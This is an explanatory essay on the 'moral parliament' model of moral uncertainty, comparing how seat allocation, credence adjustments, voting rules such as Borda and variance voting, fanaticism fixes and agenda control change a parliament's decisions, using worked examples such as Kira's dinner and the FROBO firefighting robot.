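In the second row any two theories can outvote the third, so all three are equally powerful despite their very different sizes. In the third row A can win any vote alone, which Newberry and Ord call "dictatorship by majority". With three theories there are no other possibilities, because the largest must have less than half the seats, exactly half or more than half. So no distribution of seats gives three theories 50%, 30% and 20% of the power under simple majority rule.

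This affects how much the source of the credences matters. If the delegates vote by majority, both ways of counting the philosophers' endorsements give each theory a third of the power, so it makes no difference which is used. But the credences of the person who strongly favours consequentialism make that theory a dictator, with all the power. When a credence is near 50%, even rounding can change which theories have power. In a parliament of 101, credences of 50%, 49% and 1% entitle the theories to 50.5, 49.49 and 1.01 seats. Rounding down leaves one spare seat. If the designer gives it to the first theory, that theory has 51 seats and becomes a dictator. If she gives it to the second, the seats are 50, 50 and 1, and the three theories are equally powerful.

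The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is a serious limitation. In Kira's parliament it gives Human Welfare 41.7%, Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork 25% each, and Animal Welfare 8.3%. But the other three theories agree on pork, so their sixty delegates outvote Human Welfare's forty every time the issue comes up. The index is most useful when the designer doesn't yet know what motions will come up. If she does know, she can work out who votes with whom.

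Under proportional chances voting, a theory's power matches its share of the seats as long as the delegates make no deals. A theory with 49 of 100 seats adds 49 percentage points to its preferred option's chance of winning, and a theory with one seat adds one.

### Adjusting credences to the situation

All this assumes that a theory's credence stays the same whatever the parliament is deciding. Szabo and Modgil think it should vary with the circumstances. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, another contains an unconscious patient, and FROBO can save only the insulin or the patient. A deontological rule directs it to the patient, but a utilitarian calculation favours the insulin if the blockade will last.

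Szabo and Modgil list four factors that might change how much weight each theory deserves, and say that there may be others:

- Resource bounds. Following a rule takes little computing power, while predicting consequences takes a lot. FROBO's hurried forecast is that the blockade will continue, but a fuller analysis would have shown that it would probably end soon.
- Uncertainty. The less anyone knows about an act's remote consequences, the less weight a theory that depends on them should get.
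- Novelty. Rules work badly in situations that their authors did not foresee, such as a ban on vehicles in a park when an ambulance needs to enter.
- Supererogation, which means doing more good than duty requires. People may think that a self-driving car in a tunnel should crash into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to spare three pedestrians. If the real tunnel is wide enough for a less drastic manoeuvre, the crash may no longer be obligatory, even if it would still do the most good.

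Szabo and Modgil apply these factors by giving each theory a separate credence for each action. One of their two methods multiplies the theory's original credence by a factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that the credences for that action add up to 1. FROBO starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. Because its forecast about the insulin is unreliable, utilitarianism gets a factor of 0.1 for the left room, and every other factor is 1. The products for the left room are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 13% for utilitarianism and 87% for deontology. The credences for the right room stay at 60% and 40%. The other method takes the smaller of the factor and the original credence instead of multiplying them, which gives 20% and 80% for the left room after rescaling.

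In this example the adjustment isn't needed. Utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and deontology scores them 0 and 3. With the original credences, MEC already favours the patient by 1.2 to 0.6. If deontology had scored the right room only 1, the unadjusted credences would have favoured the insulin by 0.6 to 0.4, and either method of adjustment would have reversed the result.

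The adjusted numbers are also hard to call credences, because utilitarianism can't be less likely to be true of the left room than of the right. They differ because FROBO can't trust its own application of the theory equally in both rooms. Combining this uncertainty with doubts about the theory itself leads to an odd result.

Szabo and Modgil's adjustments can violate the weak Pareto principle, letting one option beat another that every theory prefers. Suppose theory 1 scores option a at 8 and option b at 10, while theory 2 scores them at 1 and 2. Both rank b higher. If the adjusted weights on theories 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.1 when assessing a, but 0.1 and 0.9 when assessing b, then a gets 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3 and b gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Option a wins because its assessment gives most of the weight to theory 1, which scores both options much higher than theory 2 does.

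Whoever sets the factors therefore has a lot of power. Szabo and Modgil show that, with suitable factors, either method can turn any starting credences into any others. In this example, if the designer starts with 50% in each theory, option b wins by 6 to 4.5. To get the weights above, she only has to cut theory 2's factor for option a and theory 1's factor for option b from 1 to one-ninth. Even if she took the original credences from an impeccable survey and published them, she could still make option a win. In a choice between two options, she can make the one she wants win under MEC whenever some theory's score for it is higher than some theory's score for the alternative.

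She could also change the result by moving a theory's zero point. Adding 10 to both of theory 2's scores doesn't change what that theory recommends, and it never changes the ranking under ordinary MEC. But with separate weights for each option, a now gets 8.3 and b gets 11.8, so b wins again. Using separate weights therefore requires the designer to know how the theories' absolute levels compare, which ordinary MEC doesn't require.

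Szabo and Modgil reply that the violation need not be a defect. They regard it as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern found in most or all of them. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher overall admission rate than women, although women had the higher rate in four of the six largest departments. Men's overall rate was higher because women were more likely to apply to departments that accepted few people. The paradox explains how the result arises, but it is a poor defence of it. The department figures are surely the better guide to how Berkeley treated female applicants, and they correspond here to the theories' own rankings, which all favour b.

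Their second version of the hospital case is a stronger argument. It replaces deontology with a two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. Both theories now favor the insulin, but after adjustment the patient scores 2.61 and the insulin 2.2. The theories' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both rely on the same hurried forecast about the blockade.

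However, doubts about the blockade are doubts about the facts, which can be weighed within each theory. A utilitarian who thinks the blockade may soon end has a utilitarian reason to save the patient. FROBO may not have time to make a better forecast, but its designer could tell it to discount all hurried forecasts, which is no harder than choosing a factor of 0.1. Both theories might then favour saving the patient, so there would be no unanimous preference to override.

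A designer who wants to adjust credences can avoid the violation by using the same adjusted credences for every option in a motion. If all the delegates prefer b, it doesn't matter how many of them represent each theory. She would still need a reason for the factors she chose, and Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people ought to use either of their adjustment methods.

### Revising the seats

New arguments can also change a person's credences permanently, so a parliament that meets more than once has to decide when to hold what Newberry and Ord call "moral elections". Suppose Kira reads an argument that species membership can't matter morally. She thinks the argument is twice as likely to seem this convincing if Human Welfare is false as if it is true, so her credence in Human Welfare should fall from 40% to 25%. If she rescales the other theories in proportion, Vertebrate Welfare rises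 to 37.5%, Animal Welfare to 12.5% and No Pork to 25%. No Pork gains five seats even though the argument doesn't support a ban on pork. Kira should therefore consider how well the argument fits each of the other theories before she rescales them.

She should also avoid counting the argument twice. Suppose she lowers her credence in Human Welfare because of the argument, then lowers it again when she learns that many philosophers have abandoned the view. The second reduction is justified only to the extent that those philosophers had other reasons or are better judges of the argument than she is.

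The timing of a revision matters most when the vote is close. If the seats are split 51 to 49, moving two of them to the other side reverses the result, and someone who dislikes the result can usually find an argument for moving two seats. It seems sensible for the designer to revise the seats between motions, before she knows how the delegates would vote on the next one. She would then occasionally act on credences that are slightly out of date. If the decision is important and a strong argument turns up late, postponing the vote is better than ignoring the argument or changing the seats when she already knows the tally.

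Kira can revise the seats whenever she changes her mind, and must do so if they are to match her beliefs. In a parliament that takes its seats from a survey, the respondents can revise them only when somebody runs the survey again. PhilPapers ran its two surveys eleven years apart, in 2009 and 2020, so an argument published just after the first would not have affected the seats for more than a decade. The designer would also want to know why the answers had changed. PhilPapers compares the two sets of answers both for the same departments and for the same people. If the same people have changed their minds, an argument may have persuaded them. A change only in the departments' totals may just mean that some philosophers retired and others took their jobs.

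Letting the delegates revise the seats would be a mistake under majority rule, because a bloc with 51 of the 100 seats could award itself the other 49. A designer who decides for other people has a similar conflict of interest if she favours one theory. The obvious safeguard is to have someone else judge whether a new argument justifies changing the seats, preferably someone who doesn't know which motions are coming.

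Szabo and Modgil also imagine an AI assistant, PAL, that helps Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. When she leans towards Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint, PAL reminds her that she has previously preferred places with better-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She answers that sustainability matters more this time because the weather will be good and she will hardly be in the hotel. PAL then stores what it has learned about her values for future use. Unlike an adjustment factor, this process lets Sally make the revision herself, and for a reason. But PAL chooses which of her past preferences to mention, and it may later apply her judgement about this sunny holiday to a trip she will spend mostly indoors.

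## How the voting rule changes the result

A parliament with the same roster and seats can reach different decisions depending on how its designer counts the votes. In Kira's parliament of 100 delegates, the 40 for Human Welfare rank the pork pie first, the linguine with clams second and the lentil curry last. The 30 for Vertebrate Welfare rank the linguine first, the curry second and the pie last. The 20 for No Pork rank the pie last and have no preference between the other two. The 10 for Animal Welfare rank the curry first. This example assumes they rank the pie last, although they might rank the linguine last if it contained enough clams.

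### The same delegates, counted differently

Under plurality voting, each delegate votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. The No Pork delegates have no preference between linguine and curry, but their votes decide the result. If they all vote for the linguine, it wins with 50 votes. If they all vote for the curry, it ties with the linguine on 30 and the pie, the only option they oppose, wins with 40. The linguine needs at least eleven of their twenty votes to win outright.

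Newberry and Ord recast My Favourite Theory as absolute power for the largest party. This is harsher on the other parties than plurality voting, since Kira eats the pie however the other sixty delegates vote.

My Favourite Option, recast as approval voting, gives the linguine 50 approvals, the pie 40 and the curry 30.

When Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC) is recast as range voting, the rules for scoring the options determine the intertheoretic comparisons. The curry wins if the delegates report the invented scores from the table that introduced Kira's dinner, but the linguine wins if the designer makes every delegate score her worst option 0 and her best 1. This rescaling makes the four points that separate the pie from the curry on Human Welfare count as much as the 108 that separate the linguine from the pie on Vertebrate Welfare.

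The linguine also wins under the Borda rule. The version used here is equivalent to the one defined earlier: each delegate gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it and half a point for every option she ranks equal to it.

| Rule | Pork pie | Linguine | Lentil curry | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, No Pork votes for linguine | 40 | 50 | 10 | Linguine |
| Plurality, No Pork votes for curry | 40 | 30 | 30 | Pork pie |
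| Approval of permissible options | 40 | 50 | 30 | Linguine |
| Borda | 80 | 140 | 80 | Linguine |
| Range voting on a common scale (MEC) | −56 | −0.4 | 4.8 | Curry |
| Range voting, each theory from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.59 | Linguine |
| Variance voting | −0.33 | 0.34 | −0.01 | Linguine |

Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, but it comes first in only one row, and that row depends on scores missing from their example.

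### The case for Borda and variance voting

MacAskill and colleagues think the right rule depends on whether the moral theories score options or only rank them, and whether the scores can be compared across theories. They maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC) when the scores are on a common scale, use variance voting when the scores can't be compared, and use the Borda rule when theories only rank options.

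One argument for the Borda rule uses the case of Julia, a judge who is almost sure that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and kill several people. She can convict, acquit or order a retrial. She has 35% credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. Common-sense morality, with 34%, ranks a retrial first and conviction last, and a deontological theory, with 31%, ranks acquittal first and conviction last. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict, although she is 65% confident that this is the worst option, because both rules depend only on which options are ranked first. The Borda rule takes the full rankings into account, and gives 134 points to a retrial, 96 to acquittal and 70 to conviction.

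Head-to-head votes would also select the retrial, which beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. Voting theorists often consider it essential that a voting rule select any option that beats every other head to head. MacAskill and colleagues reject this requirement because of how rules that meet it respond when credences change.

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jane, a military commander, has to get aid through enemy territory. She uses a rule that picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. At first it picks arming her soldiers heavily, which will kill all the enemy soldiers. She then hears new arguments for a strict non-consequentialist theory and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The rule now picks bombing a munitions factory, which will kill ten engineers. Her greater confidence in the theory has led to an option that the theory ranks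 below arming her soldiers. This can't happen under the Borda rule, but MacAskill and colleagues cite a proof that it can happen under every rule that meets the head-to-head requirement.

This is a real problem for a parliament that revises its seats, but the perverse switch can occur only if no option beats all the others, either before the revision or after it. In Kira's parliament the linguine is a clear winner, beating the pie by 60 to 40 and the curry by 70 to 10, with the No Pork delegates abstaining from the second vote. A designer whose motions usually have a clear winner might reasonably prefer head-to-head votes, which also keep large families of similar views from splitting their vote.

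MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend the Borda rule when the theories supply numbers, because it discards them. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad, which amounts to range voting from 0 to 1. He wanted to be fair to the theories, but Andrew Sepielli asked why fairness should mean matching the best and worst options rather than, say, the best and the average.

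MacAskill and colleagues agree that Lockhart's choice needs a justification, and argue that it doesn't even treat theories equally. Suppose a woman has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible act is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or wrong, and lying is wrong. If Lockhart's rule covers every act she could ever face, it counts one lie on the absolutist theory as being as bad as 10 billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. The rule would then forbid her to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

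Variance voting instead rescales every theory's scores to have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean), then takes the credence-weighted average as usual. Under the absolutist theory, nearly all acts score at one of two extremes, so its variance is large for its range, and equalising the variances shrinks the gap between those extremes.

MacAskill and colleagues offer two arguments that theories have an equal say when their scores have equal variance. The first is geometrical and starts with two options, treating each theory as a point on a graph whose coordinates are its scores for them. Theories that score both options the same lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the decision. A theory's influence grows with its distance from that line, which is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Theories with equal variance therefore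 have equal influence, and the same holds for any finite number of options. The second argument considers how much the choice improves, by a theory's own standard, when a person's credence in that theory rises slightly. If she starts out completely uncertain about how her credence will be divided, the expected improvement is the same for every theory only when their variances are equal.

An equal say has a large effect in Kira's case because variance voting stretches the Human Welfare scores by about 30 times relative to the Vertebrate Welfare scores. Her slight preference for pie then becomes a major consideration. But variance voting may be the wrong method for her. Three of her four theories are forms of utilitarianism that disagree only about whose welfare counts, and one could argue that her enjoyment of the curry is worth the same on all three. They would then share a scale, and MacAskill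 and colleagues' own approach would favour MEC. The curry and the linguine score the same under No Pork, so the curry would win on the invented scores.

Under variance voting, the result also depends on how much she likes linguine. If it gives her barely more pleasure than the curry, and scores 6.1 rather than 8 for human welfare, the curry wins instead, by 0.19 to 0.06. The Borda result stays the same because the rankings haven't changed.

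### Proportional chances and the pretended lottery

Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer a rule that makes delegates bargain before they vote. Proportional chances voting works as follows:

1. Each delegate gets one vote on each motion.
2. The delegates negotiate. They may trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to vote for a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. Each option gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

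Suppose one bloc has 60 seats and another has 40. Option X is worth 10 to the larger bloc and nothing to the smaller, option Y is the reverse, and a compromise, Z, is worth 7 to each. Under majority rule, the larger bloc can pass X. Under proportional chances voting, X has a 60% chance of winning and Y has a 40% chance if the blocs make no deal, so the larger bloc expects 6 points and the smaller 4. Both do better by voting for Z, which then wins for certain. If Z were worth only 5 to each, the larger bloc would refuse, because it expects 6 without a deal.

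Voting theorists already had a similar procedure, called random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one voter and her preference decides. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the two are mathematically similar, since one way to run proportional chances voting is to draw a ballot at random. The difference is that delegates bargain before the vote. Without negotiation, the draw in the example would be between X and Y. After negotiation, every ballot is for Z, so Z wins whichever ballot is drawn.

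If the winner is actually drawn by lottery, an appalling option that gets one vote out of 100 has a 1% chance of winning. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord adopt a trick from Bostrom (2009), in which the delegates expect a lottery but the designer counts the ballots by plurality. Expecting a lottery is supposed to make large blocs negotiate with small ones, while the plurality count stops a fringe option from winning by luck.

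### When the fringe option wins

In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that this trick can produce the result it is supposed to prevent. Suppose eight blocs have 11 seats each, and each favours a different good option. Each bloc scores its own favourite 10 and the other seven good options 9. A ninth bloc has 12 seats and favours an option that the other eight score at −100.

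If each bloc votes for its favourite, the delegates think the terrible option has a 12% chance of winning. The 88 delegates who oppose it could unite behind one good option, but they think this would only move votes between good options and leave the risk unchanged. Under the supposed lottery, each bloc of 11 expects −3.97 points if they all vote separately. If they unite behind one bloc's favourite, the other seven blocs expect −4.08. They therefore stay divided, and when the designer counts the votes, the terrible option wins with 12 votes to 11 for each good option. A real lottery would have had an 88% chance of avoiding it.

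Negotiation could still save them. If someone proposed a new option worth 9.5 to each of the eight blocs, each would expect −3.64 from voting for it, and it would win easily. The objection therefore applies only when no such compromise exists or nobody thinks of it, but that seems common enough. Eight charities might be almost equally good without there being a ninth that everyone considers better.

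This problem arises because the delegates don't know the rule. If they knew that plurality would decide, the eight blocs would have a strong reason to unite, but a bloc with 51 seats would have no reason to negotiate. The designer must therefore choose between delegates who compromise because they expect a lottery and delegates who coordinate because they know that plurality decides.

One of the two fixes in the LessWrong discussion is to have the parliament vote on only two options at a time. Any of the good options would then beat the terrible one by 88 to 12. But with nine options, somebody has to decide which pairs to vote on and in what order, which gives that person considerable power over the agenda.

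The other repair is to replace plurality with something like approval voting. If the delegates approve every option they find acceptable, each good option gets 88 approvals and the terrible one gets 12. The designer must then break an eight-way tie, but the eight options are nearly equally good, so it hardly matters how she does it. A runoff between the top two options would also work here, but it is less reliable. If two terrible options had 12 votes each and no good option had more than 11, both terrible options would reach the runoff.

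Approval voting seems the better fix for motions with many options, but it requires the designer to define what counts as acceptable. In Kira's case, that definition decides the winner.

### Would Kira's parliament choose the curry?

Newberry and Ord argue that the Animal Welfare delegates have an incentive to talk others out of voting for linguine, and that everyone except the Human Welfare delegates has an incentive to talk others out of voting for pork. Both claims are true, but they explain why some delegates would ask for concessions, not why others would grant them.

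If dinner is the only motion, the Human Welfare delegates can't gain by agreeing to the curry. It is their last choice, so any lottery over the three dishes is at least as good for them as getting the curry for certain. If the No Pork delegates vote for linguine and nobody makes a deal, Human Welfare's expected score is 8.6 on the invented scores, compared with 6 for the curry.

The Vertebrate Welfare delegates would also lose by switching to the curry. They dread the pork pie, but they believe it has a 40% chance as long as forty delegates vote for it. Moving their thirty votes from linguine to curry would only exchange a 30% chance of a dish they score at 8 for a 30% chance of one they score at 6. The Animal Welfare delegates can't offer them anything on this motion, since they already want to cast all ten of their votes for the curry.

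That leaves the No Pork delegates, who would lose nothing by agreeing. Suppose Animal Welfare asks them to vote for the curry, and they agree because they think the pretended lottery gives the pie a 40% chance either way. But the designer counts the votes by plurality, so their votes for the curry help the pie, the only dish they forbid, win with 40 votes to 30 for each of the other dishes.

The No Pork delegates could use their indifference to drive a harder bargain. They might tell the Human Welfare delegates that they will vote for the curry unless nineteen of the forty switch from pork to linguine. If the nineteen switch and the No Pork delegates vote for linguine too, both groups gain, because Human Welfare's expectation rises slightly, from 8.20 to 8.22, and the apparent chance of pork falls from 40% to 21%. Linguine then wins with 69 votes. Of the deals possible within this one motion,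 those that add votes for linguine look the easiest to make.

If the delegates knew the real rule, the three groups opposed to pork could agree to vote for the curry and win by 60 to 40. But once the Human Welfare delegates saw this coming, they would switch from the pie to the linguine, which the Vertebrate Welfare delegates also prefer, and the two groups together have 70 votes. The agreement on the curry would hold only if the Vertebrate Welfare delegates kept their word when it was no longer in their interest, presumably because they expected a favour on some other motion. So the curry would win only with a deal across motions or a firm agreement among the three groups, and Newberry and Ord don't describe either.

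Their reasoning, that no delegate would strongly object to the curry, fits approval voting better. If each delegate approved every dish she didn't strongly object to, the curry would get 100 approvals, the linguine 90 and the pie 40. This is an appealing way to choose dinner for a mixed group of people, but it has a serious drawback as a response to moral uncertainty. If only one delegate cared about the clams, and the other 99 didn't strongly object to either dish, the curry would still beat the linguine by 100 to 99. A theory with 1% credence would decide what Kira eats even if the other 99 delegates preferred the linguine, which looks a lot like fanaticism.

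### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Newberry and Ord note that impossibility theorems show that every voting method has at least one important defect. The two best-known theorems have different consequences for a moral parliament because only one of them is about dishonest voters.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all four of his conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking must do the same. The collective order of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. No individual may always get her way.

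Arrow assumed that the rankings were accurate, so honest delegates don't help here. Under the Borda rule, the curry beats the pork pie by 60 to 40 if the restaurant has no linguine, but the two tie on 80 points each if it does, even though no delegate has changed her mind about either dish. My Favourite Theory avoids this problem by giving one theory all the power. Head-to-head majority votes also avoid it, but they can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

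Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses scores that mean the same thing on every theory, which is more information than Arrow allowed. Numerical scores alone are not enough to escape it. Range voting from 0 to 1 and variance voting both rescale the scores, and if the designer rescales over the available options, as MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend, adding or removing one option can change how the others compare.

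Arrow's theorem shows that any rule will violate one of his conditions for some sets of rankings. It doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that a designer can get any result she likes. A designer can still choose a rule whose failures are rare or harmless in the decisions she expects.

According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three options can win and the voting rule leaves nothing to chance, then unless one voter is a dictator, some voter will sometimes do better by misrepresenting her preferences. Newberry and Ord point out that the designer of an imaginary parliament can avoid this problem by stipulating that its members vote honestly. MacAskill and colleagues similarly note that theories can't lie to the person considering them. They therefore give no weight to a common argument for head-to-head methods, which is that these methods offer voters few opportunities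 for manipulation.

This seems right for Kira, but voting honestly can hurt delegates. Suppose the parliament uses plurality and the No Pork delegates vote for the curry. If the Vertebrate Welfare delegates vote honestly for linguine, the pie wins, which is the result they dread. If they vote tactically for the curry, their second choice, it wins with 60 votes. Forbidding tactical voting therefore prevents some manipulation, but it also stops delegates from combining their votes when honest voting would split them.

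Bargaining often requires the delegates in Newberry and Ord's version to vote for something other than their first choice, so the designer cannot simply require sincere voting. She has to allow such votes while forbidding delegates to exaggerate how much they dislike an option in order to get a better deal. She could do this by giving every delegate a complete list of the others' scores. Under a genuine lottery without deals, sincere voting would need no enforcement, because a delegate who moved her vote from her favourite option to another would only shift one percentage point of probability towards something she liked less.

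A designer who collects scores from a committee or the public can't rely on stipulation, because people may misreport their scores to get the result they prefer. If supporters of Human Welfare report their own scores for range voting on a common scale, they could claim that the curry is worth −100 to them rather than 6. The curry's average would fall from 4.8 to −37.6, and the linguine would win with −0.4. The supporters prefer linguine to curry, so they would gain by lying.

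### Discarding extreme scores

Range voting on a common scale is also vulnerable to fanaticism. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) propose fixing this by ignoring the most extreme scores.

Their example is another emergency for FROBO, the firefighting robot, which has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, with a 50% chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism scores the left-hand room −1 and the right-hand room −2, while deontology scores them −10,000 and −1,000. FROBO has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology. Under MEC the left-hand room averages −100.99 and the right-hand room −11.98, so FROBO goes to the right-hand room, even though the left-hand room scores higher under utilitarianism, the theory it is almost certain about.

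The remedy is a trimmed mean, as in sports that discard the judges' highest and lowest marks. For each option, the designer lists the theories from lowest score to highest. She removes theories from the bottom as long as their combined credence doesn't exceed a threshold, does the same from the top, and averages the remaining scores. With a threshold of 10%, deontology drops out of the assessment of both rooms and FROBO goes left.

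Szabo and colleagues also define fanaticism precisely enough to prove results about it. Roughly, a rule is fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever theories and options a person starts with, adding further theories with no more than that much credence could determine the ranking. MEC is fanatical at every level. Dividing a new theory's scores by its credence cancels the effect of its low probability, and the scores can then be spread widely enough to outweigh everything else. The trimmed mean is fanatical only above its threshold.

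The threshold can exclude minority theories, including reasonable ones. In Kira's parliament, a 10% threshold removes Animal Welfare from the assessment of the linguine, because it gives the lowest score and has exactly 10% credence. Without the only delegates who represent the clams, the linguine averages 6.2 and beats the curry, which averages at most 4.8. With a 9% threshold, no theory is small enough to remove and the curry wins as before. Szabo and colleagues favour a moderate threshold but leave its exact value to future work, although that value can decide the result in a case like Kira's.

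Clones can change the result under this rule too. If the threshold stays at 9% but Animal Welfare is listed as ten versions with 1% each, all giving the same scores, the designer removes nine of them when she assesses the linguine. The linguine then averages 5.5 and wins.

The rule can even choose an option that every theory ranks below another, because it can remove a theory from one option's assessment but not from the other's. Suppose three theories have credences of 10%, 20% and 70%. They score option A at −10, −5 and −1, and option B at −4.8, −4.9 and −0.9, so all three prefer B. With a 10% threshold, the rule removes the 10% theory from A's assessment because that theory gives A its lowest score. B's lowest score comes from the 20% theory, which is above the threshold, so all three theories stay in B's assessment. A then averages −1.89 and B averages −2.09, so the rule chooses A.

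Both failures occur because the rule removes only whole theories. If the designer instead removed exactly 10% of the credence from each end, taking part of a theory where necessary, identical clones would make no difference and an option that every theory preferred would always win. This change would not help the clams, however, because Kira would still order the linguine, by 6 to 5.25.

Szabo and colleagues also consider trimming as much as possible, which leaves only the median score. They prove that this rule is not fanatical at any level below 50%. But if one theory has more than half the credence, the median is always that theory's score, and the other theories have no effect, however high the stakes are according to them. They concede that this may be a serious drawback.

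In a moral parliament of 100, FROBO's deontologist would lose by 99 votes to one, much as she does under the trimmed mean. But she could still offer the others her vote on a motion they cared about more.

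## Who sets the motions and the options

The deontologist can make that offer only if the parliament has another motion to vote on, and the designer decides whether it does. The designer's choice of agenda can change the result even if the roster, the seats and the voting rule stay the same.

### Holding an option back

Newberry and Ord give an example with three theories, each holding a third of the seats.

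| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Theories 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B by two thirds to one third. By the same margin, B beats C and C beats A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect, because no ranking of A, B and C is consistent with all three results.

A designer can exploit the cycle by putting the options to the vote in pairs and keeping the winner of each round for the next. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B. The option she holds back until the last round always wins, so she can choose the outcome and point to a two-thirds majority for it.

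Delegates who look ahead don't prevent this. Suppose A faces B first and C waits. Theory 1's delegates see that A would then lose to C, their worst option, while B would beat C, so they vote for B in the first round and B wins. The designer now has to hold back the option her favourite can beat, rather than the favourite itself. She only needs to know whether the delegates look ahead, and in an imaginary parliament she decides that herself.

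Deals don't clearly help either. If the delegates of Theories 1 and 2 agree on B, Theory 3's delegates can offer Theory 1's delegates A, which both groups prefer to B. Theory 2's delegates can then offer Theory 3's delegates C, and so on until someone ends the negotiations.

A real lottery reduces the designer's advantage. Under proportional chances voting without deals, each option has a one-third chance if a single motion includes all three. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, and delegates vote for the option they prefer in each pair, C has a 5/9 chance and A and B have 2/9 each.

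In a cycle as symmetrical as this one, no option has a better claim than the others, so a designer who draws the voting order at random treats nobody unfairly. It is worse if she always saves the option she likes for the last vote, though this trick only works when there is a cycle. In Kira's parliament, the linguine beats both other dishes head to head, so it wins in any order.

Cycles are also hard to prevent by design. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's finding that every way of handling uncertainty about facts is problematically reckless, problematically timid, or intransitive, as in the cycle among A, B and C. They conclude that avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily means accepting intransitivity.

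### How far a series of votes can go

The designer can do more damage when there are more options. Suppose three theories with equal seats are dividing a budget of £100. The designer proposes a series of changes to the division, and each delegate votes only according to which division gives their own theory's cause more.

| Vote | Current division | Proposed division | In favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
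| 1 | 34, 33, 33 | 35, 34, 0 | Theories 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 35, 34, 0 | 0, 35, 1 | Theories 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 0, 35, 1 | 1, 0, 2 | Theories 1 and 3 |

After three votes, each won with a two-thirds majority, the parliament has left £97 unspent, and every theory ranks the result below the original division. Delegates who looked ahead would accept only the first change, but that would still waste £31.

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when a majority decides on several dimensions at once, a series of majority votes can normally lead from almost any option to almost any other. The final option can even be dominated, meaning that some alternative is better according to at least one theory and worse according to none.

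Imagined delegates meet only some of the proof's conditions. McKelvey assumes that each voter's preferences vary continuously over the options, which suits a budget but not a choice between three dishes. He also assumes that no two voters have the same preferences even over a small region of the space. Forty delegates for the same theory have the same preferences everywhere, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a parliament of 100. Its result still holds in the budget example, because any two theories can outvote the third and the three blocs therefore behave like three voters. It would not hold if one theory had 51 seats, because its delegates could block every change they disliked.

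The number of dimensions matters too. Suppose the only question is how much to give to charity, and each delegate likes an amount less the further it is from her ideal. Then the median delegate's ideal beats every other amount, and the order of the votes doesn't affect the result.

Even when the theorem does apply, the series of votes needed to reach an outcome may be one that no plausible agenda would follow. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller show that it is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre of the voters' positions than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to produce outcomes near the centre.

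In other respects, a moral parliament is easier to manipulate than a real one. A chairman has to guess what the members want and whether they will vote tactically. The designer of an imaginary parliament knows how the delegates rank the options, because she worked out the rankings herself. If she has also stipulated honest voting, they can't vote tactically against her agenda.

### Agendas tried on real people

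The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and that members disagreed strongly about those. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

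Levine and Plott (1975) developed a theory of how an agenda influences a vote and reported on applying it to a real decision and in several series of experiments. They concluded that it appears possible, within a range of circumstances, to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They added that nobody yet knew the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the influence.

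A group with several hundred options can't sensibly vote on every pair, so it is likely to vote on one feature at a time. This lets the designer influence the result even when there is no cycle. Suppose the first question in Kira's parliament is whether to order seafood, and each delegate votes to keep her favourite dish available. The 40 Human Welfare delegates vote no, to keep the pork pie. The 10 for Animal Welfare vote no, to keep the curry, and the 30 for Vertebrate Welfare vote yes. The 20 No Pork delegates like linguine and curry equally, so suppose they split evenly. Seafood loses 60 to 40, and the curry then beats the pie 60 to 40.

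Kira therefore eats the curry, even though most of her delegates prefer the linguine. The Human Welfare delegates helped bring about this result, which was their last choice. If the delegates had first voted on whether to order pork, they would have rejected it by 60 to 40 and then chosen the linguine over the curry by 70 to 10.

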